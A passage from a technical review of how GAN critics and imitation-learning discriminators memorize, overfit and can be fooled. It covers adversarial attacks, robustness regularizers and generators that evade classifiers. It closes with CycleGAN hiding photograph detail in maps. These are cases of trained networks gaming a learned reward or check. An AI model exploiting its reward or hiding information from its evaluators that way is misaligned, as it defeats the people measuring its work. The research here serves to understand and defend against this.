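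A critic's limited capacity doesn't rule out memorization, because the critic only has to recognize its training images, which takes much less information than reproducing them. BigGAN's critic for small images had 88 million parameters, or about 70 for each ImageNet training image. That is too few to store the images themselves, which consist of 49,152 numbers each.

Calling 50% "chance", as both the paper and the discussion do, is also a problem, because the validation set contains only real photographs. The figure measures how often the critic accepts real images, not how often it accepts generated ones. A critic guessing at random would accept half of each. BigGAN's critic had a loss near zero, which suggests that it rejected nearly all generated images. If it accepted, say, 52% of new photographs and 2% of generated images, it would be right 75% of the time on an equal mix. That critic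 has learned something general about photographs, but its score also depends heavily on whether it has seen the photograph before.

### Did the generator copy?

Brock and colleagues did not consider the result a defect, because they saw the critic's role as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" into a useful signal for the generator. Copying by the generator would be a problem, so they searched for the training images nearest to BigGAN's outputs, both pixel by pixel and in the feature spaces of two image classifiers. The nearest images were visibly different from the outputs. The generator could also blend smoothly between very different images, which would be hard for a generator that had stored a fixed set of pictures.

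The evidence from other generators mostly agrees. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested 13 GANs and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and rebuild images), trained on between 50 and 50,000 images. They counted an output as a copy if it lay within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. None of the 13 produced a copy in 500 samples. A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, produced copies in 401 of 500 samples when trained on only 200 images. Majhi and Bagchi also ran a weaker test for whether outputs lie closer to training images than to held-out ones more often than expected by chance. It flagged three of the 13 models, which evidently leaned toward their training data without copying it.

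GANs can copy under the right conditions, though. Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, removed most of the randomness from training. They used 12,800 images, gave the generator a fixed set of noise inputs instead of fresh ones, and trained on very large batches. The critic had spectral normalization. They measured how far generated images were from the nearest training image, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255:

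| Dataset | Batches of 3,200 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 3,200, noise added to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 34.4 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 6.4 | 32.8 | 35.6 |

With the large batches and fixed inputs, outputs were nearly indistinguishable from training images. The generator has no direct access to those images, so all the detail needed to copy them must have reached it through the critic's gradient. Randomness seems to prevent much of this copying in ordinary training, so the lack of copying in BigGAN's output is weak evidence of how much the critic had memorized.

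### How a smooth critic can memorize

It may seem that a limit on the critic's slope should prevent memorization, because a critic that changes slowly cannot single out individual images. But as the previous section showed, such a limit hardly constrains scores at the distances that separate photographs. Consider a critic whose raw score is

$$f(x) = c - \text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest training image}$$

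where $c$ is a constant. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, so it satisfies the limit that spectral normalization aims for, and it incurs almost no WGAN-GP penalty. Rounding off the peak at each training image makes the slope there zero, which satisfies R1 as well. Yet a new photograph 30 units from its nearest training image, a realistic distance for CIFAR-10, scores 30 points lower than that image. Real critics need not look like this one, but the stabilizers leave room for it.

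Gulrajani and colleagues saw critics overfit when they trained large WGANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits. They used either the gradient penalty or weight clipping, an older method that keeps every weight within a fixed range. With both methods, the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated digits differed between training digits and held-out ones. With the gradient penalty, the gap gradually grew on the training digits while it shrank on the held-out ones, so the critic was getting better at separating its training digits from generated ones but worse at doing the same for new digits. They conclude that once this happens, the loss may no longer track image quality at all. They measured overfitting by comparing the critic's loss on training and held-out digits, and did not test for exploitation.

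### Held-out images that score like generated ones

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account of overfitting critics in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*. They trained StyleGAN2, whose critic has an R1 penalty, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began the same way, but eventually progress stopped and the FID started to rise. This happened sooner with less data. Around the same time, the critic's scores for training images and generated images stopped overlapping.

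Validation images began to score more and more like generated ones. Karras and colleagues turned this into a measure of overfitting:

$$r_v = \frac{t - v}{t - g}$$

Here $t$, $v$ and $g$ are the critic's average raw scores for training, validation and generated images. The ratio $r_v$ is 0 if validation images score like training images and 1 if they score like generated images. If training images average 4, generated images $-4$ and validation images $-3$, then $r_v$ is 7/8, and the critic rejects most new faces despite its perfect training accuracy. This critic behaves almost like a memorized list of training images, unlike BigGAN's, so the 50% figure is not a general property of overfitted critics.

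Measuring $r_v$ requires setting aside scarce images as a validation set. Karras and colleagues therefore preferred a second measure, $r_t$, which averages $+1$ for each training image with a positive score and $-1$ for each with a negative score. They aimed for an $r_t$ of 0.6, which means 80% of training images have positive scores.

Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), distorts every image, real or generated, before the critic sees it. Each of 18 possible distortions, such as rotations and color changes, applies with probability $p$. Training raises $p$ when $r_t$ is above its target and lowers it when $r_t$ is below. The critic rarely sees the same version of an image twice, which makes memorizing harder.

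The generator doesn't learn to produce distorted images as long as the distortions leave enough evidence of what the originals looked like. Suppose each image gets a random turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with probability $p = 0.8$. Upright images then make up 40% of the critic's input and the other orientations 20% each, so the generator can match the mix only by making upright images. If every image gets a random turn, all four orientations are equally common, and the mix gives the generator no evidence of which is right. Karras and colleagues found that distortions were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as $p$ stayed below about 0.8.

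With ADA, training on the faces converged at every dataset size Karras and colleagues tried. On 1,336 faces from museum artworks, the FID fell from 57.26 to 18.22. On CIFAR-10, the best previous FID was 5.59, and ADA with some tuning of the network reached 2.42. ADA also did significantly better than carefully tuned versions of spectral normalization, WGAN-GP and adaptive dropout. Shrinking the critic did not prevent overfitting and usually hurt. With the full set of faces and their mirror images, every kind of augmentation made the results worse, so ADA helps when data is scarce but not in general.

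Karras and colleagues judged success by image quality and by these overfitting measures, and they did not attack the finished critics. But they observed that, without augmentation, the critic's gradient came to depend on only a handful of features, which left the generator free to make images that were otherwise nonsensical. Such a critic is exploitable because it does not penalize this bad output.

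Balanced consistency regularization, a rival stabilizer, trains the critic to give the same score to an image and an altered copy of it. When the alteration was a small shift, the generator started to produce shifted faces, because this training had taught the critic not to penalize them. The shifts were harmless, but the same would happen with any change the critic learned to ignore.

### Newer generators

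Critic overfitting is still a practical concern. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* presents ADA as a way to prevent it. Many recent systems use a critic to turn a slow diffusion model into a one-step generator, and they rely on gradient penalties.

*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one such system. R1 was important for keeping the critic from overfitting and improved results significantly, while augmentation made them worse, possibly because the diffusion model had already trained on augmented images. The generator reached an FID of 3.62 with 0.2 million training images and 1.66 with 5 million. In BigGAN, R1 did not improve validation accuracy, but that is a different measurement. R1 can improve the generator's images without making the critic any better at recognizing new images.

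*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) uses a critic with billions of parameters that is "prone to collapse". The paper approximates R1 with less computation by penalizing any difference between the critic's scores for a real example and for a slightly noisy copy. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approximation to both real and generated images. It also adds a loss that discourages the generator from moving its output far from its noise input, because otherwise the generator keeps drifting between equally good solutions. The model reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet with a single step, and deeper versions reached 1.94.

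The memorizing critic above would pass the noisy-copy check at every training image if its peaks were rounded off. The penalty and the low FID are therefore weak evidence of how these critics would score a new photograph.

### The same test in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a memorizing critic can do more direct damage, because the policy often can't control the details the critic has memorized. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to handle objects using camera images. They had 100 human demonstrations of each task and used GAIL, the method from the first section that rewards a policy for looking like the expert.

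One task was to lift a red block while two irrelevant blocks lay nearby. The critic achieved perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. A policy can lift the red block perfectly and still start from a layout that appears in none of the demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues then recorded 25 more human demonstrations. The critic's scores approached 1 for the training demonstrations but were below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified competent human work as the policy's behavior. This critic already had data augmentation, and training used replay and ended episodes early once the policy began to succeed. Adding spectral normalization helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when there were extra blocks.

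A further experiment confirmed the cause. When training episodes started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the critic could no longer use the layout to tell the policy from the expert, and the policy did much better.

The problem grows as the policy improves. Early on, the critic can distinguish the policy from the expert by its clumsy movements. Once the policy moves like the expert, the irrelevant details are the only differences left, so they come to dominate the reward. Ordinary regularization cannot remove this kind of memorization without side effects, because the critic must still detect where the red block is.

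Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, gives the critic examples of what to ignore. These are the first ten frames of each expert and policy episode, before anything useful has happened. If the critic can tell expert frames from policy frames here at better than chance, it must be relying on something irrelevant, so training reverses the loss on these frames until it can't. TRAIL's critic gave similar scores to the training demonstrations and the 25 new ones. The table shows the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. The "GAIL" rows include the early cut-off of successful episodes.

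| Task and method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, GAIL | 165 | 115 |
| Lift, TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks, GAIL | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks, TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation was necessary in the harder task but far from sufficient. The rewards in the table come from the task, not the critic, so they measure real success. Żołna and colleagues did not look for bad behavior that the critic would score highly.

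### What memorization does to a reward

Like the inaccurate WGAN-GP critics in the previous section, a memorizing critic can still train a generator well, because its scores rise toward the real images. One commenter in the forum discussion speculated that the critic learns a fuzzy region around each real image and keeps pushing the generator out of these regions, which shrink as training goes on. In this account, the generator never settles on any one image, and it learns what the images have in common as it moves among them.

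This only works while the critic keeps learning, and BigGAN's generator broke down as soon as its critic stopped. If the same critic were frozen and used to measure image quality, it would reject nearly half of new ImageNet photographs. It would be a poor choice for picking the best of several images or grading a different generator.

The effect on a policy can be large. Under the imitation reward $-\log(1-D)$, a demonstration from the training set with a score of 0.99 gets a reward of 4.6. An equally good new demonstration with a score of 0.4 gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 for an undecided score of 0.5. A policy that solves the task in an unfamiliar way or in an unfamiliar room gets the same low reward, so the reward favors copying the details of the demonstrations over doing the task well.

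Tests on held-out examples can detect a critic that undervalues good work it hasn't seen, but not one that gives bad work a high score. Exploitation depends on the second error, and a critic could pass every held-out test and still make it.

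## Can tiny changes to an input fool a critic whose smoothness is constrained?

One way to look for bad images that a critic scores highly is to start from an image with a low score and search for a similar one with a high score. An adversarial perturbation is a change too small to matter to a person but large enough to change a network's output. If a generator adds such changes to its images, it exploits the critic by raising their score without improving their quality.

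The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the critic's raw score $f$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x))$$

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial symmetric GANs* that these attacks use the same gradient that trains the generator. Ordinary training therefore pushes the generator in the direction an attacker would choose, except that the generator can't set each pixel freely, because all its outputs share the same weights.

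### What a slope limit permits

Spectral normalization and the WGAN-GP penalty are both meant to keep the critic's slope at or below 1, which would make it 1-Lipschitz. The slope is measured against Euclidean distance, so small changes to many pixels can add up.

A color image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. On the usual scale from $-1$ to 1, one grey level is 2/255. Changing every value by one level moves the image by

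$$\frac{2}{255}\times\sqrt{49{,}152} \approx 1.74$$

so a 1-Lipschitz critic may change its score by up to 1.74 between two images that look identical.

Miyato and colleagues trained on ImageNet at this size with the hinge loss, which stops correcting the critic once real images score above 1 and generated ones below $-1$. Changing every value by one grey level could therefore raise a generated image's score from $-1$ to 0.74, past the midpoint of 0. Reaching the midpoint takes a distance of 1, or one grey level in a third of the values. The limit allows larger shifts at higher resolutions. One grey level everywhere permits a shift of 0.43 for a CIFAR-10 image but 13.9 for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image.

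These numbers are what the bound permits, not measurements from a trained critic. A linear critic reaches the bound if its 49,152 weights all have the same size and their squares sum to 1. Random changes of one grey level would typically shift that critic's score by only about 0.008, because they mostly cancel. A critic can therefore be steady under random noise and still be easy to fool with a chosen change. But two photographs usually lie much farther apart than 1.74, so a critic could separate real from generated images with a far gentler slope than the limit allows.

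A critic with a low slope can still be fooled. Dividing every score by ten cuts the slope tenfold but leaves the ranking of images unchanged, so the same perturbations still move a bad image above a good one.

### How strict is spectral normalization?

In most image critics, spectral normalization does not strictly limit the slope to 1, although the arithmetic so far assumes it does. These critics consist mainly of convolutions, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, to every patch of the image. This amounts to multiplying the whole image by a very large matrix, and a strict limit would require dividing the weights by that matrix's largest singular value, the layer's true norm. Miyato and colleagues instead rearrange the kernel into a much smaller matrix, with one row per output channel, and divide by that matrix's largest singular value. They state in a footnote that the two values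 differ only by a predefined constant.

That constant can be large. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel on a single channel, with all nine weights equal to 1/3, rearranges into a row of nine numbers with norm 1, so spectral normalization doesn't change it. But on a uniform patch, the layer adds nine copies of the same value, each divided by 3, so its output is three times its input. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) says it is trivial to construct cases where the small matrix gives a highly inaccurate estimate.

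These errors multiply from layer to layer. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 critic with seven convolutions and one final layer. Four of the convolutions have 3 by 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, so each input value appears in at most nine patches and the layer can stretch its input at most $\sqrt{9} = 3$ times. The other three have 4 by 4 kernels that move two pixels at a time, which gives a factor of 2. The guaranteed limit on the whole critic's slope is then $3^4 \times 2^3 = 648$ instead of 1. An actual critic's slope should be well below this limit, but Lin and colleagues found that during training a layer's true norm was usually larger than the estimate.

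They also tried the strict version, which divides by the true norm, but the critic's gradients vanished and the images were comparatively poor. Multiplying every normalized layer by 1.75 fixed the problem and brought the Inception Score close to that of the standard version. Over eight layers, though, this raises the guaranteed limit from 1 to $1.75^8$, or about 88. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level could then shift the score by 38, compared with a gap of 2.

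The critic's actual slope is probably far below the limit of 88. Multiplying the layers' limits assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the next one does. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes that such products may be too loose, and that computing the exact limit is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) offers a bound for single convolutions that doesn't depend on image size, but a critic's designer would still have to multiply these bounds across layers.

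Lin and colleagues show that spectral normalization keeps the gradients with respect to the critic's *weights* from exploding or vanishing, which they argue is why it works. They note that limiting the slope with respect to the *image* doesn't achieve this by itself. Well-behaved weight updates can therefore make a run stable even if the critic is easy to fool. They judged their runs by Inception Score, FID and gradient size, and did not attack the critics.

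### Attacks on trained critics

Two groups attacked critics directly. Liu and colleagues used FGSM to change each value in real images by at most 1/255, which is half a grey level on their scale from $-1$ to 1. Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, used PGD on critics of handwritten digits and counted the steps needed to change the critic's answer. Both groups compared an ordinary critic with one trained on perturbed images.

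| Attack and measure | Ordinary critic | Trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: accuracy on real images, no attack | 98% | 99% |
| Liu and colleagues: accuracy on real images, one-step attack | 50% | 93% |
| Li and colleagues: average steps to fool, generated images | 3.2 | 37.36 |
| Li and colleagues: average steps to fool, real images | 3.88 | 7.44 |

The ordinary critics were very easy to fool. (Li and colleagues write that their method reduced the number of steps, but their figures show an increase.) Neither ordinary critic had a gradient penalty or spectral normalization, so we can't tell from these results how a critic with either stabilizer would have done.

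The attack on real images also causes the less worrying error, since it makes the critic reject good images. Liu and colleagues argue that generated images need less attention because ordinary training already covers them. Each generator update nudges the outputs along the critic's gradient, and the critic then learns to reject the result. Li and colleagues' results don't support this, as their ordinary critic was fooled slightly faster by perturbed generated images than by perturbed real ones. But the generator that produced their digits had not converged, so the critic may not have had time to learn to reject them.

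The defenses are simple. After each normal critic step, Liu and colleagues perturb the real images with FGSM and train the critic to go on calling them real. Li and colleagues' method, Direct Adversarial Training (DAT), perturbs both kinds of image before each critic step, moving each real image toward the average verdict on generated ones and the other way round. If $g$ is the critic's objective for a real image and $\delta$ the perturbation, then for small $\varepsilon$

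$$g(D(x+\delta)) \approx g(D(x)) - \varepsilon\, g'(D(x))^2\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

The last term penalizes the critic's slope at real images, much like R1, but its strength varies by image. When the critic ranks a real image below the average generated one, the penalty's sign flips and training rewards a steep slope, which helps correct the ranking.

Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to exploitation. They checked whether the generator could produce two images within a distance of 0.1 of each other, one that the critic accepted and one that it rejected. In several GANs, a large and fluctuating share of generated images had such a neighbor. DAT kept the share low and steady. Unlike a pixel-by-pixel attack, this test finds only perturbations that the generator can make.

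### Why a robust critic gives a smooth objective

Zhou and Krähenbühl provide the theory that connects robustness to stable training. They call a critic robust in expectation if

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,|D(G(z)) - D(G(z)+u(z))|\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

for every way of choosing perturbations $u(z)$ smaller than some size $\delta$. Here $D$ is the raw score. The condition concerns the average, so one output in a thousand could jump by 10 points and add only 0.01.

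Write $L(G,D)$ for the GAN objective and $\ell(G) = \max_D L(G,D)$ for its value against the best critic. Now shift every output slightly, which gives a new generator $G+u$. The best critic for the old generator, $D_G$, may not be the best for the new one, so $\ell(G+u)$ is at least $L(G+u, D_G)$. It follows that

$$\ell(G) - \ell(G+u) \;\leq\; L(G,D_G) - L(G+u,D_G) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(D_G(G(z))) - f(D_G(G(z)+u(z)))\big]$$

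where $f$ is the part of the objective that applies to generated images. The part for real images cancels out. With the standard and Wasserstein losses, $f$ has a slope of at most 1, so the right-hand side is below $\varepsilon$ if the critic is robust. Swapping the two generators gives the same limit in the other direction. A small change in the generator's output therefore can't make the objective jump.

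The proof never uses the assumption that the critic's scores are *correct*. The Dirac-GAN's flat critic at equilibrium, for example, is perfectly robust.

To make critics robust in practice, Zhou and Krähenbühl propose two regularizers. Adversarial regularization subtracts this penalty from the critic's objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|v\|<\delta}\big(D(G(z)) - D(G(z)+v)\big)^2\Big]$$

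For the standard loss, their theorem implies that the best critic's score then changes by at most $\sqrt{2\log 2/\lambda}$ on average, which is about 1.2 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.12 for $\lambda = 100$. The second regularizer, robust feature matching, compares the outputs of the critic's second-to-last layer instead of the final scores, and also penalizes large weights in the last layer. They set $\delta$ to 0.05. Measured as a Euclidean length on images scaled from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of the distance a CIFAR-10 image moves when every pixel value changes by one grey level.

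Li and colleagues later reran both regularizers using Zhou and Krähenbühl's code, with half the learning rate and different optimizer settings. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 from both sets of runs.

| Loss and source | No regularizer | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularization | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Zhou and Krähenbühl | 34.25 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
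| Standard, Li and colleagues | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.37 | 27.89 |
| Least squares, Zhou and Krähenbühl | 32.03 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| Least squares, Li and colleagues | 25.20 | 24.40 | 26.49 | 26.05 |
| Wasserstein, Zhou and Krähenbühl | 41.58 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| Wasserstein, Li and colleagues | 29.43 | 26.03 | 27.26 | 26.83 |

In the original runs, adversarial regularization beat the gradient penalty with two of the three losses but did worse with the Wasserstein loss. In the reruns by Li and colleagues, it did worse with all three. They were promoting a rival method, which came out ahead in their comparison, but the reversal still suggests that the advantage depends heavily on the training settings.

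FID is also only indirect evidence of a critic's robustness, since it measures the generator's images. Zhou and Krähenbühl did not attack their finished critics. When they trained against PGD instead of their simpler one-step attack, the FID with the standard loss rose from 24.06 to 26.00, so training against a stronger attack can produce worse images.

### Robustness can bring stability, but stability doesn't show robustness

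Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, give an intuitive reason why a robust critic should speed up training. Let $L_D$ be the critic's steepest slope and $L_G$ the most that the generator's output can change per unit of change in its weights $w$. To turn a confident "generated" into a confident "real", the generator must raise the score by about 1, which requires

$$\|\Delta w\| \geq \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

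If the critic is steep, a tiny change in the generator's weights can be enough to fool it while barely improving the images. The critic then learns to detect that change, the generator finds another, and training takes longer. To fool a robust critic, the generator has to change its images substantially.

Rob-GAN perturbs the real images with PGD in each critic step. On 143 classes of ImageNet, it overtook a spectrally normalized GAN's Inception Score within 25 epochs at 64 by 64 pixels and within 50 at 128 by 128. Part of the gain came from a change to the loss, but adding the attacks still sped up training considerably with that loss held fixed. Liu and Hsieh also report robustness figures, but these are for a separate output that predicts the object's class, after extra training for that task, and not for the real-or-generated score.

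Other experiments suggest the same. An ordinary GAN failed to train on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.001 and above, while DAT greatly reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues' method cut the FID on bedroom photographs from 175.70 to 45.96, and adding spectral normalization lowered it to 8.00. Replacing their chosen perturbations with random noise gave no benefit, so the improvement didn't come simply from showing the critic more varied images. DAT also improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 19.75 to 17.93 when the critic already had spectral normalization, which hints that DAT removed some fragility that spectral normalization had left.

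Stable training does not show that a critic is robust, because training can be stable for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Slowing the generator or adding a replay buffer can stabilize training without limiting the critic's slope, and spectral normalization can help through its effect on the weight updates. A low slope on training images does not guarantee robustness either. When Liu and Hsieh trained an image classifier on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, the slope of its loss settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images. If critics behave the same way, an R1 penalty could stay small throughout training while the critic became easier to fool on photographs outside the training set.

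### Changes that are not tiny

Like a slope limit, these defenses constrain scores tightly only near the images they protect. Changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 image by one grey level moves it 1.74 units, while a black image and a white one are 443 units apart. A generator can move its images that far by taking thousands of small steps that each raise the score a little. Adversarial training of text reward models, covered in a later section, has the added difficulty of defining a small change to a sentence.

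Enlarging the protected region too much can make the images worse. Liu and colleagues got better images with perturbations between 0.5/255 and 3/255 per value, but stronger ones gave worse results than no defense at all. The defense was then training the critic to accept visibly degraded photographs as real.

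## What flaws do critics leave in the output of generators that trained successfully?

A critic's mistakes can also show up in the finished generator's ordinary output, without any attack. The standard test is to wait until the generator's training has ended, then train a new classifier to separate real examples from generated ones. If the classifier does this easily, the original critic left flaws uncorrected. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a careful version that trains the classifier on one part of a held-out set of real images and tests it on the other part.

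The result also says how far apart the two distributions are. If a classifier accepts a share $a$ of real images and a share $b$ of generated ones, then

$$\text{TV}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) \geq a - b$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the generator matched the data exactly, $a$ and $b$ would be equal for every classifier.

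### Testing pools of independent generators

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) trained pools of generators that differed only in their random starting points. They froze the generators, trained classifiers on images from some of them, and tested the classifiers on images from the others. A classifier can do well on this test only if it has learned flaws that separate training runs share.

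Pathak and Dufour used two very different kinds of GAN. A small DCGAN, an early convolutional design, made handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and StyleGAN2 made faces of 256 by 256 pixels. Each dataset had 70,000 real images, and they kept 14,000 for testing the classifiers. They used StyleGAN2's standard settings, including the R1 penalty, but mention no stabilizer for the DCGAN's critic. They judged the generators by FID and by eye, and measured the remaining flaws by the classifiers' accuracy. They do not report how the original critics scored the images.

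A classifier trained on digits from a single DCGAN worked well on digits from unseen DCGANs, and one trained on two or more was almost perfect. StyleGAN2 generators differed more from each other, so a classifier needed several. Pathak and Dufour used 3 generators for digits and 15 for faces. A ResNet-50, a common image classifier, then detected 99.3% of faces from unseen generators while accepting at least 95% of unseen photographs. The total variation distance between the generated faces and the photographs was therefore at least about 0.94, which means the two distributions hardly overlapped.

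### Training new generators to fool the classifiers

Pathak and Dufour then trained new generators from scratch that had to fool a frozen classifier $C$ as well as their own live critic $D$:

$$L_G = -\log D(G(z)) - \phi \log C(G(z))$$

Both networks output the probability that an image is real, and $\phi$ sets the classifier's weight. Pathak and Dufour tested the generators against other classifiers trained on a separate set of generators, to see whether they had learned something general.

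The DCGAN failed this test. With a large enough $\phi$, it fooled the classifier it was training against, but the other classifiers still detected its digits. Larger values ruined the digits altogether. StyleGAN2 needed a $\phi$ of only 0.001 and learned to fool the classifier early in training, with no loss of image quality.

How well this carried over to other classifiers depended on their architecture. The table shows the average percentage of StyleGAN2 images that unseen classifiers detected.

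| Unseen classifier | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that fooled one ResNet-50 also fooled nearly all the others, but an Inception-v3 still detected about half of its images. The two architectures evidently detect different flaws. A critic is also a single network with one architecture, so we should expect it to miss some flaws that another would detect.

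MobileNetV2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the other two, and each copy seemed to learn only some of the available flaws. Six of the ten copies formed a group in which a generator that fooled one usually fooled the rest. But all six caught a generator trained to fool one particular copy outside the group at least 98% of the time. Generators reliably fooled unseen copies only after training against several copies at once.

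### New flaws in every round

Pathak and Dufour repeated the process for five rounds, using ResNet-50 classifiers. In each round, the new generators had to fool one classifier from every earlier round, and new classifiers then trained on those generators' images. The table again shows the percentage of generated images that a classifier detected, using only images from generators it had not trained on.

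| Classifier | Round 0 images | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |
| *FID of the images* | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

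The generators always evaded detection by the older classifiers, but new classifiers always detected them again. Independent generators moved to much the same new flaws. Pathak and Dufour take this as a sign that StyleGAN2 has a preferred order of flaws and moves to the next set when training rules one out. Accuracy fell along the diagonal, which may mean that the runs were starting to diverge.

The extra loss partly explains this, because its classifier is frozen and cannot learn to penalize the flaws that replace the old ones. Only the critic, which is still training, can correct the new flaws, and critics of the same design had already failed to correct the first set.

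It isn't clear that the generators repaired anything. The round 1 classifiers detected almost none of the round 0 images, so the round 1 images must contain some trace that the earlier ones lack. New flaws may have replaced the original ones, or the generators may have added a faint pattern that causes ResNet-50 networks to classify the images as real photographs, which would be exploitation. The nearly constant FID is compatible with both explanations, and Pathak and Dufour did not test which was correct.

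The first column also shows that a highly accurate classifier can be narrow. Classifiers from later rounds caught most images from their own round but accepted at least 99% of the round 0 images, whose flaws they had never trained on. In a variant where generators had to fool only the previous round's classifier, the generators alternated between two sets of flaws, which the classifier from two rounds earlier could readily detect. This resembles the forgetting that replay is meant to prevent.

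Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) had found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *What makes fake images detectable?*. They fine-tuned a face generator to fool a classifier as well as its own critic, which was still training. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%, but accuracy recovered with a new classifier. The new classifier relied less on backgrounds and more on facial features, which suggests that the generator could clean up plain backgrounds more easily than complex textures.

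### Why independent runs share flaws

A classifier trained on some of Pathak and Dufour's generators also works on others, which would not happen if the flaws came from chance in individual runs. The runs had different random starting points but the same generator and critic architectures, data and training method, so the cause must lie somewhere in these. The experiment doesn't show whether certain details are hard for the generator to produce or the critic fails to correct them.

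Some flaws carry over between generator designs. According to *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), a classifier trained on images from ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, also detects StyleGAN's images, apparently from low-level artifacts. But successful detection may not reflect a generator's flaws. Chai and colleagues found that a difference in file format between real and generated images was enough for perfect detection scores. Pathak and Dufour guarded against this by compressing both the real and generated face images as JPEGs.

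### Droplets in StyleGAN's images

Most images from the original StyleGAN contain a blob that looks like a water droplet, a flaw researchers traced to the generator's architecture. Even when the blob is hard to see in the image, it is present in the generator's internal feature maps. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, call the blob puzzling because the critic should be able to detect it.

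The cause was a step that rescales every feature map to a standard mean and variance, which erases their relative strengths. Karras and colleagues suggest that the generator gets around this with a spike. In a 64 by 64 map whose 4,096 values typically have size 1, raising one value to 640 increases the standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so rescaling shrinks the other values to about 0.1. The generator can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map by changing the height of the spike.

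The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the rescaling step. StyleGAN2 replaces that step with one that uses the expected strength of each feature map rather than its actual values. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the artifacts to the architecture, which promotes extreme values in certain feature maps.

In perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet was missing and the picture was severely corrupted. The generator had come to depend on the droplet. Even a critic that penalized droplets would probably have scored an image with one above a corrupted image, so training put little pressure on the generator to remove them.

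StyleGAN's critic had an R1 penalty, but the generator still produced images with droplet-like artifacts. Karras and colleagues judged quality mainly by FID, which barely changed when they removed the droplets, going from 4.40 to 4.39 on faces. They did not measure how the critic scored the droplets.

The StyleGAN2 paper traced one flaw to progressive growing, a technique that makes training more stable by starting with small images and gradually adding resolution. Some details became stuck at preferred positions, so teeth kept facing the camera when the head turned. StyleGAN2 abandoned the technique.

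### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without training on matched pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs, and each has a critic. An additional loss penalizes differences between a photograph and the result of translating it into a map and back.

This creates a conflict, because maps omit details like the color of a roof. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and noticed that the reconstructed photographs were far more accurate than the maps should have allowed. One reconstruction perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid grey there.

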